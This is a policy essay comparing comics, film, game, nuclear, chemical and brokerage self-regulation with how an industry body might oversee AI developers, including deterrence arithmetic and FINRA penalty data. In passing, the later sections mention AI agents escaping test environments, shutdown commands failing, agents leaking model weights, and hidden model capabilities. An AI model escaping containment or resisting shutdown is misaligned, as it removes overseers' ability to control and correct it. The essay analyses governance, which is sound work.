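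Two of these accounts come from Gaines's side and contradict each other, so the details are doubtful. If Gaines's own account is right, the association used a rule against racial ridicule to hold up a story against racism, and gave way only when threatened with a lawsuit. Gaines resigned in October 1955, closed his comics business and kept *Mad*, which was a magazine and didn't need the seal. Several other publishers also closed in the 1950s, which Nyberg attributes partly to the Code and partly to distribution problems and the loss of readers to television.

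Dell, the largest publisher of the time, never joined. It sold Disney comics and thought its own name was a better guarantee than a seal it would have to share with former horror publishers. The wholesalers carried its titles anyway, along with *Classics Illustrated*, because they wanted to avoid trouble with the public and Dell's comics caused none. The exception probably did children no harm, but it suggests that a wholesaler's refusal worked better against a small publisher with a bad reputation than against the market leader. If cloud companies agreed to carry only approved AI models, they would likewise find it hardest to turn away the most popular one.

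Marvel tested the Code with a *Spider-Man* story about drug abuse. Nyberg reports from the association's files that Marvel asked for permission and was refused, but the request led the association to review the Code, and publishers agreed that a looser version would take effect on 1 February 1971. That same day they held a special meeting to reprimand Marvel, whose representative promised that after the three unsealed issues, dated May to July, it would publish nothing without the seal. The association then added rules on how to depict drug use. Nyberg mentions no penalty beyond the reprimand, so a large member got the central rule changed after announcing that it would break the rule and then doing so. This account is more orderly than the tale of defiance often told by Marvel's editor, Stan Lee, or the version in Recess' *The Comics Code*, in which he simply removes the seal and publishes.

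Specialist comic shops did the Code more lasting damage. Distributors who dealt only in comics began to take orders from these shops and supply them directly, so publishers could reach readers without the general wholesalers. The shops were willing to stock comics without a seal. New publishers outside the association made comics for adults, and even its members created separate lines for the specialist shops to avoid review. In the 1980s DC called the 1971 code an embarrassment and considered dropping the seal. The association responded in 1989 with broad public principles and detailed secret rules.

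Marvel left in 2001 and started rating its own comics. DC gave up the seal in January 2011, and Archie, the last publisher using it, soon followed. The association dissolved and donated the rights to the seal to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, a free-speech charity, according to the fund's *The Comics Code*.

### Film ratings

Hollywood's trade association, by then called the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), introduced age ratings in November 1968. Breen's office had refused a seal to films on forbidden subjects. The new rating board gave almost any film a label indicating who should be allowed to see it. The association no longer had to treat every film as if a child might be watching, so studios could make films for adults about subjects the Code had banned.

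The ratings also helped keep governments out. In April 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could forbid the sale to minors of sexual material that adults were free to buy. On the same day it struck down a Dallas film classification law as too vague, but a more carefully drafted law might have survived. The studios and cinema owners preferred one national system of their own to dozens of local ones.

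A producer submits the finished film to a board of parents, who watch it and vote on a rating. The producer can accept the rating, cut the film and resubmit it, appeal, or release it unrated, though the big studios have promised to have their cinema releases rated. Many large cinemas won't book a film that is unrated or rated NC-17, which nobody under 18 may see. Studios therefore often cut a film until it earns an R, which admits under-17s with a parent or guardian.

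No US federal law requires cinemas to check customers' ages. Owners enforce the ratings because they depend on the goodwill of local parents and would rather turn away some teenagers than face a law with penalties. They also lose little money, since a 15-year-old who can't get into one film can buy a ticket for another at the same cinema. But they needed prompting from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which reported in September 2000 that entertainment companies routinely aimed violent products at under-17s and that retailers made "little effort" to keep children from buying them (FTC, 2000). The cinema owners' association responded by reaffirming its policy of checking identification, and its members appointed compliance officers.

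DVDs let studios get round the ratings by cutting scenes to get an R for cinemas and then restoring them on an "unrated" disc. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) found that, for the twelve best-selling violent R-rated films on sale in both versions in 2007, the unrated disc outsold the rated one by about eight to one on average. The lack of a rating, which could keep a film out of many cinemas, had become a selling point on DVD. One film was advertised as "too hardcore for theaters". The FTC wanted studios to have the new versions rated, but the MPAA required only a notice, on packaging and in print advertisements, giving the original rating and warning that the disc contained different material. A third of the parents in the FTC's survey did not know that a film rated for cinemas could be released unrated on DVD.

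### Video games and a hidden scene

The American games industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, also in response to a threat from Congress. Nintendo and Sega had spent hearings on violent games attacking each other, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot box disclosure fines are a joke*, and the board was the industry's compromise with legislators.

For a boxed game, the publisher fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, language and gambling, and sends a video of typical play that includes the most extreme scenes. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating, according to ESRB's *Ratings Process*. The raters are full-time, anonymous employees with no ties to the industry, Game Developer reports. The publisher can accept the rating, change the game and resubmit it, or appeal, though publishers have hardly ever appealed. After release,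 ESRB's testers may play the game to check whether the publisher left anything out.

No law requires a video game to have a rating, but few games can do without one. Goomba Stomp, a games website, reported around 2018 that the console makers were requiring a rating on every physical game, including small runs sold only by specialist websites. Shops also tend to refuse unrated games, and the big chains rarely stock games rated Adults Only (18 and over). A publisher of an expensive console game therefore needs a rating of Mature (17 and over) or lower.

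The raters worked from material the publisher sent them, so they could miss content the publisher left out. *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* went on sale in October 2004 with a Mature rating. Its developer, Rockstar Games, had disabled an interactive sex scene but left it on the disc. In June 2005 a Dutch programmer released software known as "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the scene on home computers. The following month the ESRB changed the rating to Adults Only, and major chains took the game off their shelves. Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, cut its sales forecast and produced a new version without the scene. The FTC charged the companies with misleading buyers about the game's content. They settled in 2006 without paying a fine, but accepted an order that exposed them to penalties if they did it again.

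The original rating was wrong, but shops enforced the corrected one within days. The correction didn't affect the millions of copies people had already bought. The ESRB now requires publishers to disclose locked content if it could affect the rating. An AI reviewer would have to search for hidden abilities rather than rely on disclosure, because a developer may not know everything its model can do.

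In 2006 the ESRB also changed the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* after release, from Teen to Mature, and raised its maximum fine for incomplete disclosure to $1 million. According to Engadget's *ESRB* (2006), the board's president, Patricia Vance, told a House subcommittee that June that it could also suspend a publisher from the rating system. Suspension would be a much heavier penalty than a fine for a company that relied on shops. Correcting a label can also cost more than the fine, because the board may make a publisher put stickers on every box still in a warehouse or shop.

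The ESRB has confirmed to GamesIndustry.biz that it has fined publishers for poor disclosure, but it won't discuss the fines publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether any came close to $1 million. The European ratings board, PEGI, does publish some of its penalties. It fined Activision Blizzard €5,000 for failing to disclose that *Diablo Immortal* contained loot boxes, which are random items that players pay for. GamesIndustry.biz calculated that the company made that back in less than five minutes, at the rate the game earned in its first month.

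Online sales have weakened this system too, mainly because there are too many games for anyone to monitor. A developer of a download-only game fills in a questionnaire, and software assigns the rating at once. The ESRB can correct a wrong rating quickly, which it can't do for a boxed copy already sold, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. When the researcher Leon Xiao checked 100 games he knew contained loot boxes, only 29 had the right label on Google's app store. Some online shops never joined the system. In November 2009 the ESRB's website listed 75 games for mobile phones, when Apple's store alone offered thousands.

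### Sending teenagers to the shops

The FTC measured how well shops and cinemas enforced the labels. A contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds, whose parents drove them to a shop or cinema but stayed out of the transaction. Each teenager tried to buy an M-rated (Mature) game, a ticket to an R-rated film, an R-rated DVD, an unrated DVD, or a CD with the music industry's warning about explicit content. The FTC's 2003 survey covered 899 shops and cinemas in 39 states. In 2009 the teenagers made 1,250 visits in 49 states and Washington, D.C., with 250 for each type of product.

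The table shows the percentage of teenagers who managed to buy each product. The FTC ran the last survey in the spring of 2012 and published it in March 2013.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs | Unrated DVDs | Labelled CDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | – | – | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | – | – | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 81 | – | 83 |
| October 2005 to January 2006 | 42 | – | – | – | – |
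| 2006 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 47 | 51 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 58 | 72 |
| November 2010 to January 2011 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 47 | 64 |
| April to June 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 47 |

Game shops were once as lax as music shops but became stricter than cinemas. With about 250 visits per product, chance alone could move a figure of 20% by about five points either way, so the small changes mean little. The fall from 85% to 13% is far too large to be due to chance.

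Part of the drop from 42% to 20% may come from a change in method. Until 2006 the teenagers went to the nearest shop. From 2008 the FTC assigned them to chains according to market share, and the big chains were already stricter. In the FTC's games-only survey of 406 stores in 2005–06, national sellers sold to 35% of the teenagers and local or regional ones to 63%. All the game sellers in the 2008 survey were large chains, so the fairer comparison is between 35% and 20%, a drop of 15 percentage points instead of 22.

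The surveys can't show what caused the rest, because shops faced several pressures at once and there was no comparison group of shops that didn't. In 2006 the ESRB launched a council of retailers whose members accepted undercover checks twice a year. Around the same time, many state and federal lawmakers were pushing to ban the sale of violent games to minors, as Reuters reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Survey*. The FTC was also publishing results for each chain by name, which gave the worst chains a reason to improve.

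Careful staff can't be the whole explanation, because the same chains enforced game ratings more strictly than film ratings. In 2008 Best Buy sold M-rated games to 20% of the teenagers who tried to buy them, but R-rated DVDs to 62% and labelled CDs to 53%, the FTC (2008) found. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to about half of those who tried. By 2009 all eight of the big game retailers had a policy against selling M-rated games to under-17s, and at seven of them the till prompted the cashier to ask for identification. Only three of the seven large DVD sellers had any such policy. A policy alone achieved little, since Kmart and Borders had one for music and still sold labelled CDs about as readily as their competitors. The prompt at the till may have mattered more. The music label also gave cashiers less to enforce, because it warned of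 explicit content without naming an age.

The threat of legislation probably helped start the improvement, but shops didn't become less strict when it faded. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors. The rate of sales to minors was still 13% a year later, though a single survey so soon after the ruling is weak evidence that shops would stay strict.

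A child who was refused a game at the till may still have played it. The FTC found that six large retailers would all sell an M-rated game online to someone with a gift card, which a teenager could buy for cash. Others could borrow a copy or ask a parent. But the surveys may exaggerate how often children bought such games, because the FTC's shoppers were assigned to try to buy them. *Latest FTC "Secret Shopper" Survey Shows Improving Ratings Enforcement* (2008), a post on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, pointed out that games cost $20 to $60 and that the price may stop more children than the rating does. The FTC also did not use these visits to test whether the ratings were accurate or whether the games harmed children.

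### Whom a label protects

Labels worked in these industries when the main sellers had a reason to respect them, usually fear of angry parents or a new law, and producers could not easily bypass those sellers. Specialist comic shops, unrated DVDs and app stores each gave producers another way to reach customers, and the labels were much less effective there.

A label would constrain the largest AI developers less, because they sell directly to their users. Cloud providers and app stores could still pressure smaller developers by refusing models that failed a review, and business customers might insist on a label before buying from any developer.

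A label on a comic or a game mainly helps people avoid something they don't want for themselves or their children. A parent who doesn't buy *San Andreas* has dealt with most of the risk to their child, even if other families buy it. A hospital can't protect itself from a model that is good at hacking by declining to buy it, because the danger comes from other people's use. To protect the hospital, sellers would have to withhold the model from anyone likely to misuse it, or from everyone. They would have to do so before the first sale, because a stricter rating later would not stop an attacker who had already downloaded the weights.

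## Inspection by peers in nuclear power and chemicals

The safety of people living near a nuclear reactor or chemical plant depends on how the company runs it every day, whether or not they buy its products. The American nuclear and chemical industries each founded a safety programme after a disaster. The nuclear programme sends inspectors to members' plants, while the chemical programme for years let members assess themselves.

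### How INPO inspects a plant

The nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that every organisation responsible for running or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member since then. In 2007, INPO had 27 members, about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million. Members funded it through dues, and 14 of their senior executives made up its board.

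A team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years. It includes experienced staff from other utilities, and INPO borrowed more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The team examines maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and training. It also watches the plant's operators in simulator exercises and, where possible, the reactor starting up or shutting down. It judges the plant against standards that often go beyond the law. Members help write these standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

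The utility receives a written report of strengths and weaknesses. In a private meeting, the team also gives the chief executive a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced). The team can use this meeting to pass on suspicions too subjective for the report. The utility then commits to specific repairs, and the next team checks whether they worked.

INPO keeps the reports from the public but compares companies to put pressure on their leaders. The ratings grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which INPO had prepared indicators on every plant. The CSIS slides list full attendance at the annual conference as part of the design. A company's poor results can embarrass its chief executive even in a closed meeting of peers, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

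If a utility doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive raises the problem with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though by 2007 it had never done so. A suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, can check INPO's reports for anything that might affect whether a plant is insurable.

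Insurance can discipline companies only to a limited extent. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and that the government provides another tier of cover above that. Insurers have less reason to prevent losses they won't have to pay for.

Oversight of training is more independent. A separate board accredits each plant's training programmes and can put them on probation or withdraw their accreditation. At most two of its five sitting members may come from utilities, and the pool of potential members includes people nominated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. A body for AI could similarly use developers' expertise without giving them a majority when it rules on one of them.

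### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO), was a test of what INPO could do about a utility that failed to improve. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and described the problems as longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency did not charge a safety violation.

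On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both working reactors at Peach Bottom to shut down. According to a later account by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), the grounds were operator misconduct, corporate malfeasance and disregard for the safety of people nearby. PECO's president, John H. Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988, after the release of an unusually critical INPO report that called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry".

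INPO had therefore found serious problems more than two years before the NRC shut the plant down, but its private criticism had not fixed them. INPO was good at finding problems and pressing for new management, and its later report may well have helped to force Austin out. By then, though, PECO had two idle reactors and had to satisfy the NRC before it could restart them.

King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plants itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO's rules also require it to make sure that utilities report any defect that federal law requires them to report. A utility can thus expect INPO to keep its ordinary weaknesses confidential, but it can't use INPO to hide a violation.

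Joseph Rees wrote the best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). King and Lenox report that Rees thought INPO had greatly reduced the risk of nuclear accidents, helped by the small number of companies, regulation that limited competition between them, and the NRC's presence as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The industry's results improved. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of its possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns. Workers' accident rates and collective radiation doses had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. These are INPO's own figures. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed to the improvement, because there was no group of American plants outside it for comparison. The utilities also had a commercial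 reason to cooperate, since a reactor that rarely shuts down unexpectedly sells more electricity.

In 2002 the industry discovered that corrosion had badly damaged the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO's regular inspections had not prevented it. INPO blamed the plant's safety culture, meaning the priority that managers and workers gave to safety, and called the event a defining moment for the industry. It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers, assess its own culture and investigate unexplained readings. In 2003 INPO started special visits to look for this kind of corrosion, and in 2005 it added safety culture principles to its inspection standards.

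Every plant carried out INPO's recommendations, a good result for a voluntary body. But INPO made them only after the damage had occurred, more than twenty years after it began inspecting plants. Inspections every two years depend heavily on what the inspectors think to look for and what the plant's staff have noticed and written down.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's disaster was the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts. By this time the American chemical industry was one of them. The share of the public that viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

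The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in the mid-1980s and had versions in 45 countries by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in the United States in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which covered areas including pollution, worker safety, emergency planning and the transport of chemicals.

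The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so.

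In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, contacted 192 participating plants with nine questions about policies that they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced visits by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) explain in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that the visits were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. Both programmes used the term "peer review", but INPO's visits were much more intrusive.

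### Members and non-members

The chemical industry is easier to study than the nuclear industry because many companies stayed outside the programme and the government publishes data on toxic emissions from each plant. King and Lenox used these data for 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted got a worse score. They combined the scores of each company's plants and tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

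Companies with worse scores were more likely to join, as were large companies, well-known brands and those in the dirtier branches of the industry. A well-known company would want to protect the industry's reputation because it shared that reputation. A dirty company might join for the same reason, or because membership made it look like its cleaner competitors. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Without inspections or expulsions, the association couldn't tell which members were serious. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified similar collective-action problems in the programme.

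After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation among similar plants. But the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's permanent characteristics. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to detect a difference. The data give good reason to doubt that the programme helped, but weaker reason to think it did harm.

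The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but that doesn't by itself show that the programme worked. When King and Lenox compared the years before and after it began, they found that the annual rate of reduction had risen by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about two among members. One explanation they offer is that the programme led the public and regulators to scrutinise companies outside it more closely.

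Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They looked for reasons to join that wouldn't change pollution at the plant they were studying. For instance, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join without directly affecting pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership would have cancelled several years' progress.

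The size of this estimate is uncertain. The method fails if a company that cleans up one plant applies what it learned there to its other plants. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase of 7% to 9% in pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither the draft nor the published study found that members reduced their pollution on average.

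The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate less than a quarter as large, though still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses. The programme may have done better on accidents, despite having no penalties, because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, whereas its neighbours bear most of the harm from its routine pollution.

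### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outsiders, starting in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report in saying that his research with Lenox played a direct part in the programme's reform. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that industry representatives had defended the programme by pointing to its new management system and outside checks on security. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

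Researchers have not detected a benefit from third-party certification, although it should have fixed the programme's most obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents.

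| Study | Plants and years | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Emissions compared with similar plants | Members improved more slowly, but not significantly so in the stricter test |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted pollution | 15.9% higher for members |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents per 100 plants a year | 2.99 or 0.66 fewer for members, depending on the method |
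| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Effect of certification on emissions | None detected |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Effect of certification on accidents | None detected |

These results don't prove that certification was useless, because serious accidents are rare and a modest effect would be hard to detect. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggest that plants already had their own reasons to follow safety rules, which would leave certifiers little to add. They also report that by 2002 government regulation had come to require much of what the programme did.

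The certifiers also checked management practices, which a company can follow faithfully without cutting its emissions much. The White House Accord's first deadlines have the same weakness, since a developer could meet them all and still release an unsafe model.

### Could AI developers inspect each other?

Thomas brought the nuclear case into the AI debate in April 2026, mainly to answer people who think insurers could keep developers safe. He points out that the utilities created INPO after both regulation and insurance had failed to prevent Three Mile Island, and that the NRC still monitors the industry closely. He classes INPO as unsupervised, unlike the body he proposes for AI. INPO signed up the whole industry, which supporters of a voluntary body could cite, but it had two advantages that SAFA lacks. The utilities already needed federal licences for their reactors when they joined,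 and leaving INPO would now threaten their insurance.

The utilities also knew that an accident at any one of them could hurt them all. AI developers only partly share this risk. When the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, other developers could keep selling their models. A much worse accident might lead to restrictions on every developer, and fear of that could persuade them to accept inspections. But the chemical companies had the same fear after Bhopal and set up a programme without serious checks. King and Lenox explain that the companies shared a reputation, which an association can protect by changing public perceptions instead of reducing pollution.

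A regulator like the NRC would make more difference. AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, and they submit models to CAISI voluntarily. A developer might tell inspectors less if the inspectors' report could lead to another sudden order like the one against Fable 5. A utility can be more open with INPO because federal rules specify which defects the utility has to report.

Competition is probably the greatest obstacle to peer inspection in AI. When INPO was established, regulation protected most utilities from direct competitors, so they could let another company's engineers inspect a plant with little risk of losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn which training methods worked and when the next model was due. Even METR, which doesn't sell models, has no access to model architecture under its agreement with Anthropic.

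Still, the nuclear utilities kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete. INPO forbids members to use this information for commercial advantage, and that rule seems to have survived deregulation. The industry is changing again, and Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes INPO as eager to show its value to new entrants as well as established utilities. AI developers could start peer inspections with subjects that reveal little about how to build a better model, such as how they contain agents during tests. Independent evaluators could inspect the more sensitive subjects, though they would lack the peers' recent experience of running a frontier laboratory.

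Inspectors can also compare reactors much more easily than AI models. Reactors of the same type share many parts and run for decades, so INPO can spot a problem that no single plant would notice. For example, after failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, INPO began sending specialists to examine them. Thomas estimates that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members. If it followed INPO's schedule, each member might replace its main model several times between visits. The body could still count events that are broadly comparable across companies, such as an agent escaping a test environment or a shutdown command failing.

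It would also have to decide who sees the results. Confidentiality helps INPO because utilities have a reason to hide mistakes that could end up in the newspaper or in a lawsuit. But Peach Bottom's neighbours could not act on a warning that INPO gave only to PECO. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the inspectors' work. Because the government published every plant's emissions, King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had not worked. Nobody outside the nuclear industry can do a similar study of INPO's ratings.

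An AI industry body could send its full inspection reports to a regulator, keep trade secrets from competitors, and publish each company's incidents and overdue repairs. INPO already does part of this by encouraging plants to let the NRC read their inspection reports on site.

The chemical studies also suggest that peer inspection would be most likely to work for risks that threaten the developer itself. A developer suffers directly if its own agents damage its systems or leak its model weights, so it has reason to listen to another company's engineers on how to prevent that. It suffers much less if a customer uses its model to attack a hospital. Inspectors who found weak safeguards against such misuse would be asking the developer to delay a profitable release mainly for other people's benefit, and Responsible Care did badly when it relied on companies to make that kind of sacrifice.

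## Fines, suspension and expulsion

A penalty such as suspension from INPO can deter members without being used if they believe it would be imposed and expect to lose more from it than they would gain by breaking the rules. To deter an AI developer about to launch a model, the penalty would have to be very large.

### When breaking the rules pays

Suppose a developer can gain an amount G by releasing a model that has not passed review. Let p be the chance that the industry body catches and penalises the developer, F the fine, and L its other losses, such as customers who leave or damages it has to pay. On average, the violation does not pay when

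p(F + L) ≥ G.

Dividing both sides by p shows that the penalty, F + L, must be at least G/p. If the body catches half of all violations, the developer has to lose at least twice what it gained, and if the body catches a tenth, at least ten times as much.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $70 billion a year, and skipping review gives it a 30-day head start that raises that month's revenue by 5%. Suppose also that p is 0.5. One month's revenue is about $5.83 billion, so the gain is about $0.29 billion and the penalty has to reach about $0.58 billion. A $1 million fine, the most that either California or the video-game ratings board can impose, is less than 0.2% of that penalty, and the extra revenue from the head start would cover it in about two and a half hours.

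The 5% and the 0.5 are guesses, but the revenue figure is close to Anthropic's. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $16.95 billion for July to September, or about $68 billion annualized. OpenAI's revenue is less clear, because it first indicated to investors that its September sales were running at nearly $70 billion a year, then gave a figure of almost $50 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), most of the difference came from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners that OpenAI leaves out. Both OpenAI figures are run rates, which are often one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

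The required penalty changes much more with the other assumptions than with the choice between those revenue figures.

| Annual revenue | Effect of the head start | Chance of a penalty | Gain | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | 5% more for a month | 50% | $0.29 billion | $0.58 billion |
| $50 billion | 5% more for a month | 50% | $0.21 billion | $0.42 billion |
| $70 billion | 5% more for a month | 10% | $0.29 billion | $2.9 billion |
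| $70 billion | 5% more for a year | 50% | $3.5 billion | $7 billion |

Revenue overstates the gain in one respect, because serving more customers costs money. Anthropic's operating expenses were higher than its revenue that quarter. But a head start can be worth far more than a month of extra sales. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November. If a successful launch raised that by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain $1.4 billion, nearly five times the gain in the first example.

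The formula also assumes that the developer will be able to pay. Thomas argues that AI companies will discount the risk of being sued over a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed their assets. An industry body should therefore penalise a developer for skipping the test, whether or not the model hurts anyone. This also makes p easier to raise, because checking whether a developer ran a test is much easier than tracing a cyberattack to a particular model.

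### How FINRA punishes a firm

Stan reports that SAFA's founders are modeling it on FINRA. FINRA's disciplinary cases usually start with an examination of a firm's records and practices, a complaint, or a suspicious pattern of trades. If investigators think the firm has broken a rule, they can offer a settlement called a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent. The firm accepts a penalty and gives up its right to a hearing, but it doesn't have to admit anything. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025) includes a typical small case, in which the Boston firm Hoopoe Capital Markets accepted a censure and a $20,000 fine "without admitting or denying" the findings.

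If the firm won't settle, FINRA files a formal complaint and a panel hears the case. The panel can impose a heavier penalty, and it can punish the people responsible as well as the firm. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) describes a case against the Utah broker Wilson-Davis in which the firm's fine was $490,000. One of its executives, Byron Barkley, faced a $25,000 fine, a six-month suspension from supervisory roles and an order to retake his qualifying exams. He and the firm appealed to the SEC.

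FINRA can also expel a firm or bar a person permanently. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm has to stop dealing with the public. A barred person can't work for any member firm. Resigning early offers little protection, because FINRA can still bring a case for two years after a member leaves.

FINRA's *Key Statistics* shows how often it used these powers from 2020 to 2024. The figures include some cases FINRA handled for stock exchanges.

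| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Repayments to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
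| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* reports that failures to prevent money laundering drew more in fines than any other kind of violation. Using FINRA's public announcements and databases, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 cases, down from 552 the year before (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). It also counted ten fines of $1 million or more, down from fifteen, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Fewer cases could mean that firms behaved better, that there were fewer firms, or that FINRA had become more lenient. Brian Rubin, who co-wrote the law firm's analysis, thinks FINRA now prefers to have firms fix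 less serious problems rather than punish them.

In 2025, FINRA's fines on more than 3,000 firms totaled about an eighth of the penalty in the AI example. Fines of that size may be large enough for brokers, who gain much less from a typical violation. But if an AI body copied them, they would be small compared with what a developer could gain by releasing a model early.

FINRA's heavier penalties fall mostly on individuals. In 2024 it barred 182 people and expelled four firms. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* reports that it expelled Reid & Rudiger, a small firm, and barred its co-founders. The same page reports a $20 million fine on UBS Financial, part of one of the world's largest banks, for failures in preventing money laundering. Expelling a firm of that size would disrupt many innocent customers. An AI body might have only a dozen members, most of them with customers who depend on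 their models, so it would face that problem nearly every time it considered expulsion.

### Misconduct that the penalties missed

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides the best evidence on what happens to brokers after they misbehave. It uses FINRA's public records to follow everyone registered as a financial adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015, more than a million people. Its measure of misconduct includes regulatory penalties, criminal convictions, customer complaints that ended in a payment, and dismissals after an allegation.

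About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and roughly a third of those had offended more than once. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that paid less and already employed more advisers with records.

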